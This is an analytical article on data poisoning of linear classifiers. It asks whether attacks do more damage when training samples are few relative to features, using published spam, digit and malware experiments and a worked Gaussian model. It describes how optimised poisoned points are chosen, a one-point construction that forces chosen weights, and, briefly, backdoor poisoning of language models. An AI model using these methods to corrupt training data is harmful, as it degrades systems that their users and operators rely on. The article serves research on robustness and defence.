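# Why data poisoning does more damage when training samples are few relative to features

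## Poisoning, features and training samples

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as an adversary's control over a subset of the training data, whether by inserting examples or by modifying existing ones. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The attacker sends junk mail padded with many words that appear in legitimate mail. Once the filter's operators retrain it on these messages, it treats those words as evidence of spam and starts blocking mail that people want.

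In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) poisoned the same proportion of the training data for a spam filter and a handwritten-digit classifier. The digit classifier's error rose more than tenfold, far more than the spam filter's. They attributed this to the digit task's "relatively small training set, compared to the number of features". The explanation fits ordinary statistical intuition, but they gave it in half a sentence and did not test it.

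### Linear classifiers

Both systems were linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes by adding up a score. Each input must first be converted into a list of numbers, called features. For a spam filter, a feature can be as simple as a 1 if the message contains the word "free" and a 0 if it does not. Paudice and colleagues described each email by 54 such features. For a handwritten digit, the features are pixels. MNIST, the standard collection of these images, stores each digit as a 28 by 28 grid of grey levels, which makes 784 features. Researchers usually rescale each grey level to lie between 0 and 1.

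The classifier has one weight for each feature and a constant called the bias. With features $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, the score is

$$w^\top x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

and the prediction is its sign, say plus for spam and minus for legitimate mail. Take a toy filter with weights of +2 for "winner", +1 for "free" and −2 for "meeting", and a bias of −0.5. A message with "free" and "winner" in it scores 2.5 and goes to the spam folder. One with "free" and "meeting" scores −1.5 and gets through. The inputs that score exactly zero make up the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. Indiscriminate poisoning of a linear classifier comes down to tilting or shifting that surface.

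Training chooses the weights and bias that minimise a loss, which measures how badly the scores match the labels of the training examples. Paudice and colleagues used squared loss, the average of $(w^\top x_i + b - y_i)^2$ over the training examples, where the label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The support vector machine, another common linear classifier, uses the hinge loss $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b))$, which is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Both losses grow without limit as an example's score moves further to the wrong side, so a single extreme example can outweigh many ordinary ones. Users care about the test error, the share of new examples that the trained classifier gets wrong.

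### The attacker

Attackers poison training data for different purposes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes indiscriminate poisoning, meant to raise the error on ordinary test data as a whole, from targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen test inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker leaves ordinary accuracy intact but trains the model to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of an image. Evasion is a separate kind of attack, in which the attacker alters an input to the trained model rather than its training data, as a spammer does by misspelling a suspicious word.

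The claim about samples and features concerns indiscriminate poisoning, which is difficult because the attacker has to change the model's behaviour on a large share of its inputs. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) raises the question of how someone who controls 1% of the training data could add 10% to the test error. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) achieved an increase of this size in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They trained classifiers on 100 digit images each and added one crafted image. In the runs they show, the error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%.

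Figures like these depend on what the attacker knows. Most of the experiments assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, which NIST calls a white-box attack. Paudice and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic but defend it as a way to measure the worst case. Biggio and colleagues add that an attacker without the real training set could use a substitute drawn from the same source. The measured damage can still fall short of the worst case, because finding the best set of poisoned points is computationally intractable in general. Attackers instead adjust their points step by step until the error stops rising, which can happen before they find the best set.

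Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker controls. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels on genuine examples and leaves the features as they are. In a clean-label attack, the attacker perturbs the features slightly and somebody else supplies the correct labels. In the strongest attacks, the attacker sets both. How realistic that is varies with the application. Biggio and colleagues single out spam as an awkward case, because a spammer can write any message but cannot guarantee how the recipient will label it.

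The feasible set is the range of feature values that a poisoned point may take. For example, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and a word is either present or absent. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) model poisoning as a game with these limits. The attacker adds a limited number of points from the feasible set to a clean training set, and the victim trains on all the data without knowing which points are poisoned.

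Hoang (2024) proves in *The poison of dimensionality* that, if no feasible set restricts the attacker's points, one point is enough to make an undefended linear or logistic regression settle on any weights the attacker chooses. Each training example contributes a gradient, and training settles where the gradients sum to zero. The attacker picks the target weights $w$, adds up the honest examples' gradients there, and constructs one point whose gradient cancels the sum. Under squared loss the gradient from a point $(x, y)$ is proportional to $(w^\top x - y)\,x$, so if $g$ is the gradient required, the features $x = g$ with the label $y = w^\top g - 1$ will produce it. Against a large training set $g$ may have to be very large, and a limit on feature values rules such a point out. The attacker then needs more points, and how many depends on the size of the training set and the number of features.

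### Counting samples, features and poison

The samples-to-features ratio, n/d, is the number of clean training examples, n, divided by the number of features, d. Theorists often work with its inverse, d/n, written γ. A filter trained on 200 emails with 54 features each has a ratio of about 3.7. A digit classifier trained on 800 images of 784 pixels each has four times as many examples, but its ratio is only about 1.02. Paudice and colleagues used these sizes.

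The attacker adds k poisoned points to n clean ones, and the poisoned fraction ε is k/n, so 5% poisoning of 200 emails means 10 extra messages. Some researchers, including Biggio and colleagues, divide by the contaminated total instead, which gives ε/(1 + ε). A fraction of 3% barely changes, but 20% becomes 16.7%.

### Overfitting and regularisation

A linear classifier on d features has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the weights and the bias. Barring coincidences such as duplicate examples, it can therefore match any labels, even random ones, on up to d + 1 training examples. The training loss then falls to zero whether or not the classifier has learned a real pattern. This is the extreme form of overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on fresh data because it has fitted random quirks of the sample along with the pattern.

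With fewer examples than parameters, there are infinitely many perfect fits under squared loss. Hoang notes that with at least as many examples as parameters, the best fit is unique if the features are drawn from a continuous distribution. When examples only just outnumber parameters, that fit is fragile because the training examples scarcely vary along some combinations of features, so a handful of labels decides the weights there. A large literature on "double descent" reports that, with unpoisoned data, test error can fall again once features far outnumber examples, so overfitting does not always get steadily worse as features are added.

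The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that the learner adds to the training loss. Paudice and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top x_i + b - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty (after an attack the sum runs over the poisoned points too, and n + k replaces n). This version, the lasso, pushes many weights to exactly zero and so discards features. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights instead, which shrinks them without usually removing any. At λ = 0 there is no regularisation. If λ is too large, the penalty flattens the real pattern as well as the noise.

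Practitioners commonly choose λ by cross-validation. They hold back part of the training data, train on the rest with several values of λ, and keep the value that does best on the part held back. Poisoning the training data therefore also corrupts the choice of λ. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and for their digit experiment they fixed a single λ for all levels of poisoning.

If a few labels can swing the weights when n is close to d, a few malicious labels may well be able to swing them further. This needs its own argument, though, because overfitting is about random errors and an attacker chooses errors deliberately.

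### Two ways to measure damage

The clean error is the test error without poisoning, and the poisoned error is the test error with it. Dividing the poisoned error by the clean error gives the error multiplier, and subtracting the clean error from the poisoned error gives the increase in percentage points. Which attack was worse can depend on which measure is used. The first two rows of the table are invented, and the others come from attacks by Suya and colleagues on support vector machines with ε at 3%. Adult is a dataset of census records.

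| Task | Clean error | Poisoned error | Error multiplier | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented task A | 2% | 8% | 4 | 6 |
| Invented task B | 20% | 35% | 1.75 | 15 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 10 | 2.7 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 24.7% | 1.15 | 3.2 |

The attack multiplies task A's error by more but adds more percentage points to task B's. If both were spam filters, the attack would misclassify 15 more messages in every hundred on B and only 6 more on A, yet A's users would notice a bigger change relative to the error rate they were used to. The two measures also rank the real cases differently. Suya and colleagues use percentage points, so they class the pair 6 and 9 as robust and the pair 4 and 9 as moderately vulnerable. By the multiplier, 6 and 9 is the worst of the three cases. They acknowledge that the ratio to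 the initial error "might matter more" in security-critical uses, but don't pursue the point.

Part of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. A classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes is wrong half the time, so an attack that reduces a classifier to guessing multiplies a clean error of 2% by 25, but a clean error of 20% by only 2.5. Errors on easy tasks can grow by larger multiples because they start small, which is a reason to treat "more than tenfold" with some care and to quote both measures every time.

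### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that, at a fixed poisoned fraction ε, damage increases as the ratio of samples to features falls. If so, doubling the number of samples n should reduce the damage, doubling the number of features d should increase it, and doubling both should leave it roughly unchanged.

Recent theory suggests that the ratio of features to samples, d/n, matters. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study backdoors in the proportional regime, the limit in which n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. They find a noise effect proportional to d/n that vanishes from the analysis when samples far outnumber features. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, solve a regression model in which the damage to performance on clean data follows one power of ε when d/n stays fixed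 and a different power when data are ample. Neither result shows that the ratio explains the gap between digits and spam, which has at least four other possible explanations.

The number of features might matter by itself. Hoang shows that attackers can hold a linear model at any weights they choose once the number of features, d, exceeds about 169/ε², even when the learner limits or outvotes extreme pulls on the weights. When ε is 1%, the threshold is roughly 1.7 million features. It does not depend on the number of samples, n, and the theorem is proved for training sets with tens of thousands of honest examples per feature, where a rule based on n/d would predict safety.

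Alternatively, the absolute number of poisoned points might matter. If so, poisoning at a fixed ε should do more damage to the larger training set, because it contains more poisoned points, whereas the ratio predicts less damage. The best-known evidence comes from backdoors in language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well against models whose clean training data differed in size by a factor of more than 20.

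Suya and colleagues favour class separation as the explanation. They find that linear classifiers resist indiscriminate poisoning when the two classes are far apart with little spread and the set of feasible poisoning points is small. These factors don't include the number of samples or features.

Regularisation also tends to vary with the ratio of features to samples, since people use it when samples are scarce. Paudice and colleagues trained their spam filter without regularisation (λ = 0), on the grounds that it had few features for the size of its training set, but trained their digit classifier with a penalty. The two tasks therefore differed in the learning procedure as well as in the data.

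## The digit and spam-filter experiments

### How the attack chooses its points

Paudice and colleagues set up their attack as one optimisation problem wrapped around another. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the victim fits weights to the clean examples plus whatever the attacker has added. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the added points that make the trained classifier do worst on a validation set, a separate batch of clean examples that the attacker keeps for scoring. If $S_{\text{train}}$ is the clean training set, $S_{\text{poison}}$ the added points, $S_{\text{val}}$ the validation set and $L$ the loss, the attacker wants

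$$\max_{S_{\text{poison}}} L(S_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} L(S_{\text{train}} \cup S_{\text{poison}},\, w).$$

The poisoned points don't appear in the outer loss. They affect it only by changing the fitted weights $\hat{w}$. To find out which way to move a point $x_p$, the attacker therefore multiplies two sensitivities:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial x_p} = \frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x_p} \cdot \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \hat{w}}.$$

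Calculating how the weights affect the validation loss is routine. Calculating how the poisoning point affects the weights is harder, but the attacker can do it without retraining the model each time the point moves. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the fitted weights, and it must still be zero after the point moves slightly and the weights adjust. This condition gives a set of linear equations for the adjustment.

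The search itself has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the clean data and find the genuine examples that would incur the largest loss if they carried the opposite label. Copies of these, with their labels flipped, are the starting points. The labels stay fixed from then on.
2. Retrain with all the poisoned points included, and compute the gradient for one of them.
3. Move that point uphill. If the move takes it outside the feasible set, put it back at the nearest permitted position.
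4. Go on to the next point, and keep cycling through them until the validation loss stops changing.

Paudice and colleagues illustrate the search on an invented problem with two features. They drew 25 training points from each of two neighbouring clouds, confined all points to a square from −4 to 4 in each direction, and gave the attacker a single point. The attacker's point moved away from the genuine data until the edge of the square stopped it from going further, and the decision boundary shifted noticeably.

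The changes to digit images are visible. Biggio and colleagues used an earlier version of this attack on support vector machines. When they started from a 7 labelled as a 1, the search straightened the 7's lower stroke. When they started from a 9 labelled as an 8, it made the bottom of the 9 rounder.

Such a search can miss the most damaging attack. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tested a version of the problem on eight datasets, using a solver that can in principle prove an attack optimal. Their reformulation gave much tighter upper bounds on the possible damage, but proving an attack optimal remained difficult. A better search might also improve the attack on one task more than on another.

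### Digits against spam

For the spam filter, Paudice and colleagues used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. They reduced its word frequencies to 54 yes-or-no features and removed duplicates, which left 4,100 messages. They split these at random ten times. Each split had 200 messages for training the filter and 400 for the attacker's validation set, and most of the rest served as test data. They let the features of the poisoned messages vary continuously during the search, then rounded them to 0 or 1.

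The digit classifier's task was to distinguish 7s from 1s. It had 800 training images, and the attacker had 1,000 validation images, again in ten random splits. The penalty strength λ was chosen by cross-validation on training data that already included the poisoned points at their starting positions.

Without poison, the spam filter misclassified 11.2% of test messages. Its error rose to 16.0%, 17.4%, 18.5% and 19.5% when the poisoned fraction ε was 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The digit classifier's error rose from 3.7% without poison to 8.7%, 21.0%, 29.6% and 39.1% at the same fractions. At 20% poisoning, the spam filter's error was 1.7 times its clean value, an increase of 8.3 percentage points, and the digit classifier's was 10.6 times, an increase of 35.4 points. Paudice and colleagues attribute this gap to the digit task's shortage of samples.

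At 5% poisoning, however, the two attacks raised error by nearly the same amount, 4.8 percentage points for spam and 5.0 for digits. Spam error rose to 1.4 times its clean level and digit error to 2.4 times, but these multiples differ mainly because the digit classifier had the lower clean error. Going from 5% to 10% poisoning added 12.3 points to the digit error and 1.4 to the spam error. The digit classifier was just as short of samples relative to features at 5% as at 10%, so the ratio alone does not explain a gap that appears only above 5%.

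The spam filter's clean error was also too high to rise tenfold. A fairer measure is how far each classifier moved from its clean error towards the 50% error of random guessing. At 20% poisoning, the spam filter had covered about a fifth of that distance and the digit classifier about three quarters. At 5%, both had covered between 11% and 12%. The digit classifier was more fragile under heavy poisoning by all of these measures, but the evidence for a difference under light poisoning is weak.

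The digit results also varied far more between splits, with a standard deviation of 16.0 percentage points at 20% poisoning, compared with 1.9 for spam. With ten splits, the standard error of the 39.1% average is about 5 points, so "more than tenfold" could easily have been eightfold or twelvefold. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap with spam. Paudice and colleagues suggest the spread may come from keeping λ fixed, which made the attack suboptimal.

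Simply flipping the labels of existing training messages raised the spam filter's error to 18.0% at 20% poisoning, only 1.5 points below the optimised attack, so redesigning the messages gained the attacker very little on this task. One plausible reason is that each feature can only be 0 or 1, and rounding at the end undid part of the search. If so, some of the gap between the spam and digit results comes from differences in how much freedom the attacker had.

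### Same features, different sample sizes

Experiments with the same features but different numbers of training examples give a more direct test. Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that separated 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0, with a samples-to-features ratio of only 0.13. A single poisoned image added at least 10 points to the error. Paudice and colleagues used the same 784 pixels but eight times as many training images, and 40 poisoned images (ε = 5%) added only 5.0 points.

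However, Biggio and colleagues present their single-image figures as example runs, not averages. When they repeated the attack on many random samples with more poisoned points, the error still rose steadily as they added points, but it varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the small training and validation sets. *Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on MNIST dataset*, a tutorial for SecML, a software library that tests the security of machine learning, trains a support vector machine on 100 images of 5s and 9s and adds 10 poisoned ones. In a single run, the error rose from 6.4% to 54.6%, which is worse than random guessing. At the same ε of 10%, the average error for Paudice and colleagues' 800-image classifier was 21.0%.

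*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) reports less damage with a larger training set. Its attack does not need training to run to completion at every step. The target was a logistic regression, another linear classifier, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images raised its error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. A convolutional neural network in the same test was barely affected. The poisoned fraction was 1%, as in Biggio and colleagues' experiment, but the error rose by 2.3 percentage points instead of 10 or more, even though the attacker had ten poisoned images instead of one. These results suggest that a larger clean sample protects a digit classifier, and that the absolute number of poisoned images is a poor guide to the damage.

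Muñoz-González and colleagues also trained a classifier for all ten digits on 1,000 images. Sixty poisoned images nearly doubled its error. Paudice and colleagues measured a similar increase, 2.4 times, with 5% poisoning on 7s and 1s, even though a ten-digit linear classifier has 7,850 adjustable numbers instead of 785 because it needs separate weights for each digit.

The spam results follow the same pattern. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on 100 Spambase emails, half as many as Paudice and colleagues used, and the error rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. They count poison as a share of the contaminated total, so 15% means about 18 poisoned emails, or an ε of 18%. Paudice and colleagues' filter reached only 19.5% error with 40 poisoned emails. Part of the difference must come from the clean error, since a filter with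 55 adjustable numbers starts out worse with 100 training examples than with 200. Muñoz-González and colleagues show their clean error only on a graph, so the increase due to poisoning cannot be calculated exactly.

These comparisons mix several kinds of linear classifier, which probably matters less than it seems. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested poisoned points designed against logistic regression on a classifier trained with squared loss, and vice versa. The damage was very similar in both directions.

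### Same sample size, different features

The evidence is less consistent when the number of training examples stays fixed and the number of features changes. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the same attack on a second dataset, which describes software by 400 yes-or-no features, such as the files and registry keys it modifies. The classifier had to recognise ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Like the spam filter, it had 100 training examples and yes-or-no features, but its samples-to-features ratio was 0.25 instead of 1.9. They describe the results as similar to those for spam, although a rule based on the ratio would have predicted considerably more damage.

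Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, report a pattern closer to the rule. They trained the same hinge-loss classifier on 100 examples from each of three datasets. The attacker flipped labels one at a time, always choosing the flip that raised the validation error most. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 for breast cancer data with 30 features, by 4.5 for Spambase with 54, and by 6.0 for the digits 1 and 7 with 784. Because the attacker could not alter the features, differences in the range of permitted feature values cannot explain this ordering.

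Oddly, however, going from 30 features to 54 raised the multiplier by 1.7, while going from 54 to 784 raised it by only 1.5. The clean errors also differ between datasets, which affects any multiplier. The Spambase multiplier of 4.5 is also far above the 1.7 that Paudice and colleagues found for their optimised attack on 200 emails. Changing the training set size, the loss and the attack therefore changed the multiplier more than switching from spam to digits did.

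### A tenfold rise at a higher ratio

Paudice and colleagues adapted an attack that had already raised error tenfold on a task with more samples per feature than the digit task. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers to detect malicious PDF files. Their 114 features were counts of keywords in each file's structure, capped at 20 and rescaled to between 0 and 1. With 300 training files, they had 2.6 samples per feature, closer to the spam filter's 3.7 than to the digit classifier's 1.02. Adding 75 poisoned files raised the lasso's error from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression did slightly better.

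Measured by the multiplier, the PDF detector was damaged about as badly as the digit classifier, which had less than half as many samples per feature. The ratio of samples to features predicts the damage better when it is measured in percentage points. The increase was 8.3 points for spam, 18 for PDF files and 35.4 for digits, which is the order the ratio predicts, even though the PDF attacker had a somewhat larger poisoned fraction. Three datasets cannot establish a trend, but these results show how much the conclusion depends on the measure of damage.

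The table lists the attacks that added optimised points. The ε column gives the added points as a percentage of the clean training set. Percentages originally based on the total of clean and added points have been converted.

| Task | Source | n | d | n/d | ε | Clean error | Poisoned error | Multiplier | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Paudice and colleagues | 200 | 54 | 3.7 | 5% | 11.2% | 16.0% | 1.4 | 4.8 |
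| Spam | Paudice and colleagues | 200 | 54 | 3.7 | 10% | 11.2% | 17.4% | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Spam | Paudice and colleagues | 200 | 54 | 3.7 | 20% | 11.2% | 19.5% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| PDF malware | Xiao and colleagues | 300 | 114 | 2.6 | 25% | 2% | 20% | 10 | 18 |
| Spam | Muñoz-González and colleagues | 100 | 54 | 1.9 | 18% | graph only | up to 30% | – | – |
| Digits 1, 5 and 6 | Muñoz-González and colleagues | 1,000 | 784 | 1.3 | 1% | 2% | 4.3% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
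| All ten digits | Muñoz-González and colleagues | 1,000 | 784 | 1.3 | 6% | graph only | graph only | almost 2 | – |
| Digits 7 and 1 | Paudice and colleagues | 800 | 784 | 1.02 | 5% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Digits 7 and 1 | Paudice and colleagues | 800 | 784 | 1.02 | 10% | 3.7% | 21.0% | 5.7 | 17.3 |
| Digits 7 and 1 | Paudice and colleagues | 800 | 784 | 1.02 | 20% | 3.7% | 39.1% | 10.6 | 35.4 |
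| Digits 5 and 9 (one run) | SecML | 100 | 784 | 0.13 | 10% | 6.4% | 54.6% | 8.5 | 48.2 |
| Three digit pairs (example runs) | Biggio and colleagues | 100 | 784 | 0.13 | 1% | 2–5% | 15–20% | 3–10 | 10–18 |

### What else changes with the ratio

Paudice and colleagues' two tasks differ in several ways besides samples per feature. The digit attacker had four times as many poisoned points at every ε, because the training set was four times as large. The tasks also differed in clean error and in how hard the classes were to separate. A low clean error doesn't by itself mean that a task is fragile. Suya and colleagues tested two datasets that both started with a low error, and poisoning raised the error by a large amount on a version of the Enron email dataset but by only 2.7 points on the digits 6 and 9.

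The images and emails also differ in their feasible sets, and this difference is hard to separate from the number of features. When every feature lies between 0 and 1, the squared length of a point can be at most d, so it can reach 784 for an image but only 54 for an email. Under squared loss, a point's influence on the weights grows with its length. Adding pixels therefore gives the attacker longer, more influential points to choose from, as well as lowering n/d. The images also allowed intermediate feature values, which the emails did not.

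A further complication is that only the digit classifier had a penalty. Xiao and colleagues argue that the lasso is a poor choice under attack because it concentrates the weight on few features, whereas ridge regression spreads it out and so reduces the influence of each training point. The fixed λ may also have exaggerated the damage, since Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) find in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that holding λ constant makes learners look more fragile than they are.

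The table's ratio of 1.02 samples per feature counts all 784 pixels, including those near the border that are blank in every 7 and every 1. Those pixels give the learner nothing to fit in the clean data, so the number of samples per informative feature was higher.

The number of training samples alone cannot explain the results, because the digit classifier had four times as many as the spam filter and was not safer. The number of features and the ratio n/d both predict this result. An experiment that varies only n or only d cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of that variable. Isolating the ratio would require increasing n and d in proportion on one dataset, with ε, the loss and the method of choosing λ unchanged, and checking whether the damage stays the same.

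None of these experiments did that, although Xiao and colleagues had proposed studying the ratio of training set size to number of features three years before Paudice and colleagues invoked it. Hoang comes closer by training linear classifiers on varying numbers of random features computed from MNIST images, but the attacker in that test corrupts the gradients during training rather than adding images to the data.

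## A worked example: weakened signal against sampling noise

A hand calculation on a very simple model lets us change n and d separately while everything else stays fixed, which the experiments did not do. In the model, positive examples scatter around a point μ and negative examples around −μ, so the two centres are 2|μ| apart. The scatter in each of the d directions follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The calculations below use |μ| = 2. At that distance the classes overlap slightly, and even a classifier built from the exact μ would get 2.3% of new examples wrong.

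Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used this model to study evasion attacks, with a very simple classifier. It multiplies each training example's features by its label, which turns the negative cloud over onto the positive one, and takes the average:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

The rule has no bias term because the best boundary passes through the origin. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) proves that no other method does better than this rule on clean data when the classes are equally common, their means are drawn at random, and n and d are large.

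### The clean error

Each term $y_i x_i$ is μ plus a noise vector with d independent entries of variance 1. Averaging n of them leaves μ as it was and cuts the variance of each noise entry to 1/n. A vector's squared length is the sum of its squared entries, so

$$w = \mu + \text{noise}, \qquad |\text{noise}|^2 \approx \frac{d}{n}.$$

Anderson and Phillips (2025) point out in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that this squared length stays very close to d/n from one sample to the next. The noise in a single example has a squared length of about d, so with 784 features a typical example is about 28 units from the origin, although its class centre is only 2 units away from it.

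In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The noise in w therefore barely changes $w \cdot \mu$, which stays close to |μ|², but it makes w longer. By Pythagoras, |w|² ≈ |μ|² + d/n.

A new example multiplied by its label is μ + z, where z is fresh noise. The classifier gets it wrong when $w \cdot \mu + w \cdot z$ is negative. The term $w \cdot z$ is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation |w|, so

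$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w \cdot \mu}{|w|}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is 16% and Φ(−2) is 2.3%. Doubling w changes nothing, because the numerator and denominator both double. Only the angle between w and μ matters.

The digit task has d = 784 features and n = 800 training samples, so d/n = 0.98. Then |w| = √4.98 ≈ 2.23, and the error is Φ(−4/2.23) ≈ Φ(−1.79) ≈ 3.7%. The real digit classifier had the same clean error, but the match comes from choosing |μ| = 2, so it is not evidence for the model.

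### Adding the poison

The attacker now adds k = εn points of length √d, each of which points opposite to μ once multiplied by its label. The attacker can do this by placing a point far out on the positive side and labelling it negative, or the reverse. The poisoned points don't stand out by length, since a clean example also has length of about √d.

Together the k points take ε√d off the average in the direction of μ. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give the same figure for how far outliers at this distance can drag a sample mean. (Dividing by n + k instead of n would only rescale w.) The poisoned points are identical and add no noise of their own. The signal, meaning the part of w that lies along μ, therefore falls from |μ| to

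$$s = |\mu| - \varepsilon\sqrt{d},$$

while the noise stays as it was. The poisoned error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|\, s}{\sqrt{s^2 + d/n}}\right).$$

At ε = 5%, the attacker adds 40 points to the 800. These points remove 0.05 × 28 = 1.4 units of signal and leave 0.6. Then $w \cdot \mu$ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and |w| is √(0.36 + 0.98) = 1.16. The error is Φ(−1.04), or 15.0%, which is 4.1 times the clean error and 11.3 percentage points above it.

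With 8,000 training examples and the same 784 features, 5% poisoning means 400 points, and the signal again falls to 0.6. But d/n is now only 0.098, so |w| is √(0.36 + 0.098) = 0.68 and the error is Φ(−1.77), or 3.8%, compared with 2.4% without poisoning. The poisoning weakened the signal equally in both cases, but it harmed the classifier less here because the larger sample left less sampling noise.

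The angle between w and μ follows the same pattern. With 800 examples, sampling noise alone produces an angle of about 26 degrees, and the poison increases it to 59. With 8,000 examples, the poison increases the angle from 9 degrees to 28, so the poisoned classifier trained on 8,000 examples is about as closely aligned with μ as the clean one trained on 800.

For the spam filter's dimensions (d = 54 and n = 200), the poisoned points are only 7.3 units long. At 5% poisoning, they remove 0.37 units of signal and leave 1.63, and the error rises from 2.6% to 2.8%.

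### Removing signal and drowning it

The product ε√d determines how much signal the attacker removes, and it does not depend on the number of samples n. The ratio d/n determines how much noise the remaining signal must exceed. Adding features helps the attacker by increasing both, while adding clean samples at a fixed ε reduces only the noise.

The table applies 5% poisoning to five combinations of n and d, all with |μ| = 2.

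| d | n | d/n | Signal left | Clean error | Poisoned error | Multiplier | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 200 | 0.27 | 1.63 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 784 | 2,900 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 2.6% | 6.5% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 784 | 8,000 | 0.098 | 0.60 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 784 | 800 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 3.7% | 15.0% | 4.1 | 11.3 |
| 1,568 | 1,600 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.7% | 48.4% | 13.2 | 44.7 |

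The top two rows have the same ratio and the same clean error, but the attack raises the error by about 20 times as many percentage points in the second row. The bottom two rows also share a ratio, but doubling both n and d takes the classifier from 15.0% error to little better than guessing. In this model, clean error depends on n and d only through their ratio, while error under attack also depends on the number of features.

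This comparison assumes the extra features are useless, since |μ| stays at 2 while d doubles. If every new feature separated the classes as well as the old ones, |μ| would grow in proportion to √d, and the attacker would remove the same fraction of the signal as before.

Class separation matters even more. With 784 features and 800 samples, raising |μ| from 2 to 3 lowers the poisoned error from 15.0% to 0.5%, a much larger gain than the one from ten times as much data. (The clean error falls to 0.2%, so the attack still multiplies it by 2.4, an increase of 0.3 points.)

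The ratio works best as a guide when poisoning is light. At ε = 1% and d = 784, the attack adds about 0.5 points of error with 800 examples and about 0.05 with 8,000, so ten times the data cuts the damage to roughly a tenth. Halder and colleagues find a sharper contrast in their regression model, where rare, very large examples carry much of the signal. For one level of rarity, damage grows as ε to the power 2/3 when d/n stays fixed, but as ε to the power 3/2 when data are ample, so at small ε ample data leads to far less damage.

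Without sampling noise, d/n is zero and the formula reduces to Φ(−|μ|) for every positive s, so a classifier with a tenth of its signal left predicts as well as an intact one. Flynn and colleagues identify this dependence on sampling noise in backdoor attacks. For two classes of small colour photographs with d/n at about 0.32, they calculate that sampling noise accounted for 19.7% of the variance in a linear classifier's scores. When they leave the noise out, their theory no longer explains why clean accuracy varied with the strength of the attacker's trigger.

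### When more clean data stops helping

The signal reaches zero when ε equals |μ|/√d, which is 2/28, or 7.1%, with 784 features and 27% with 54 features. At this threshold the classifier does no better than chance. Beyond it, s is negative, so w points the wrong way and the classifier gets most examples wrong.

Past this point, a larger training set increases the error. At ε = 10% and d = 784, the signal is −0.8. The error is 90% with 800 clean examples and 97% with 8,000, because the larger sample has less noise and the classifier follows the reversed direction more closely. Collecting more clean data helps only if the number of poisoned points does not grow with it. If the attacker is limited to 40 points, 8,000 clean examples reduce ε to 0.5%, and the error stays close to its clean value.

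Suya and colleagues prove a similar reversal for a classifier with a single feature, trained with the hinge loss on unlimited data. The attacker puts points at the two ends of the feasible set, and with enough of them the best-fitting weight changes sign. In both models, a classifier is harder to flip when the classes are well separated, but its error is higher once flipped. With |μ| = 2, the flipped classifier's error approaches Φ(2), or 97.7%.

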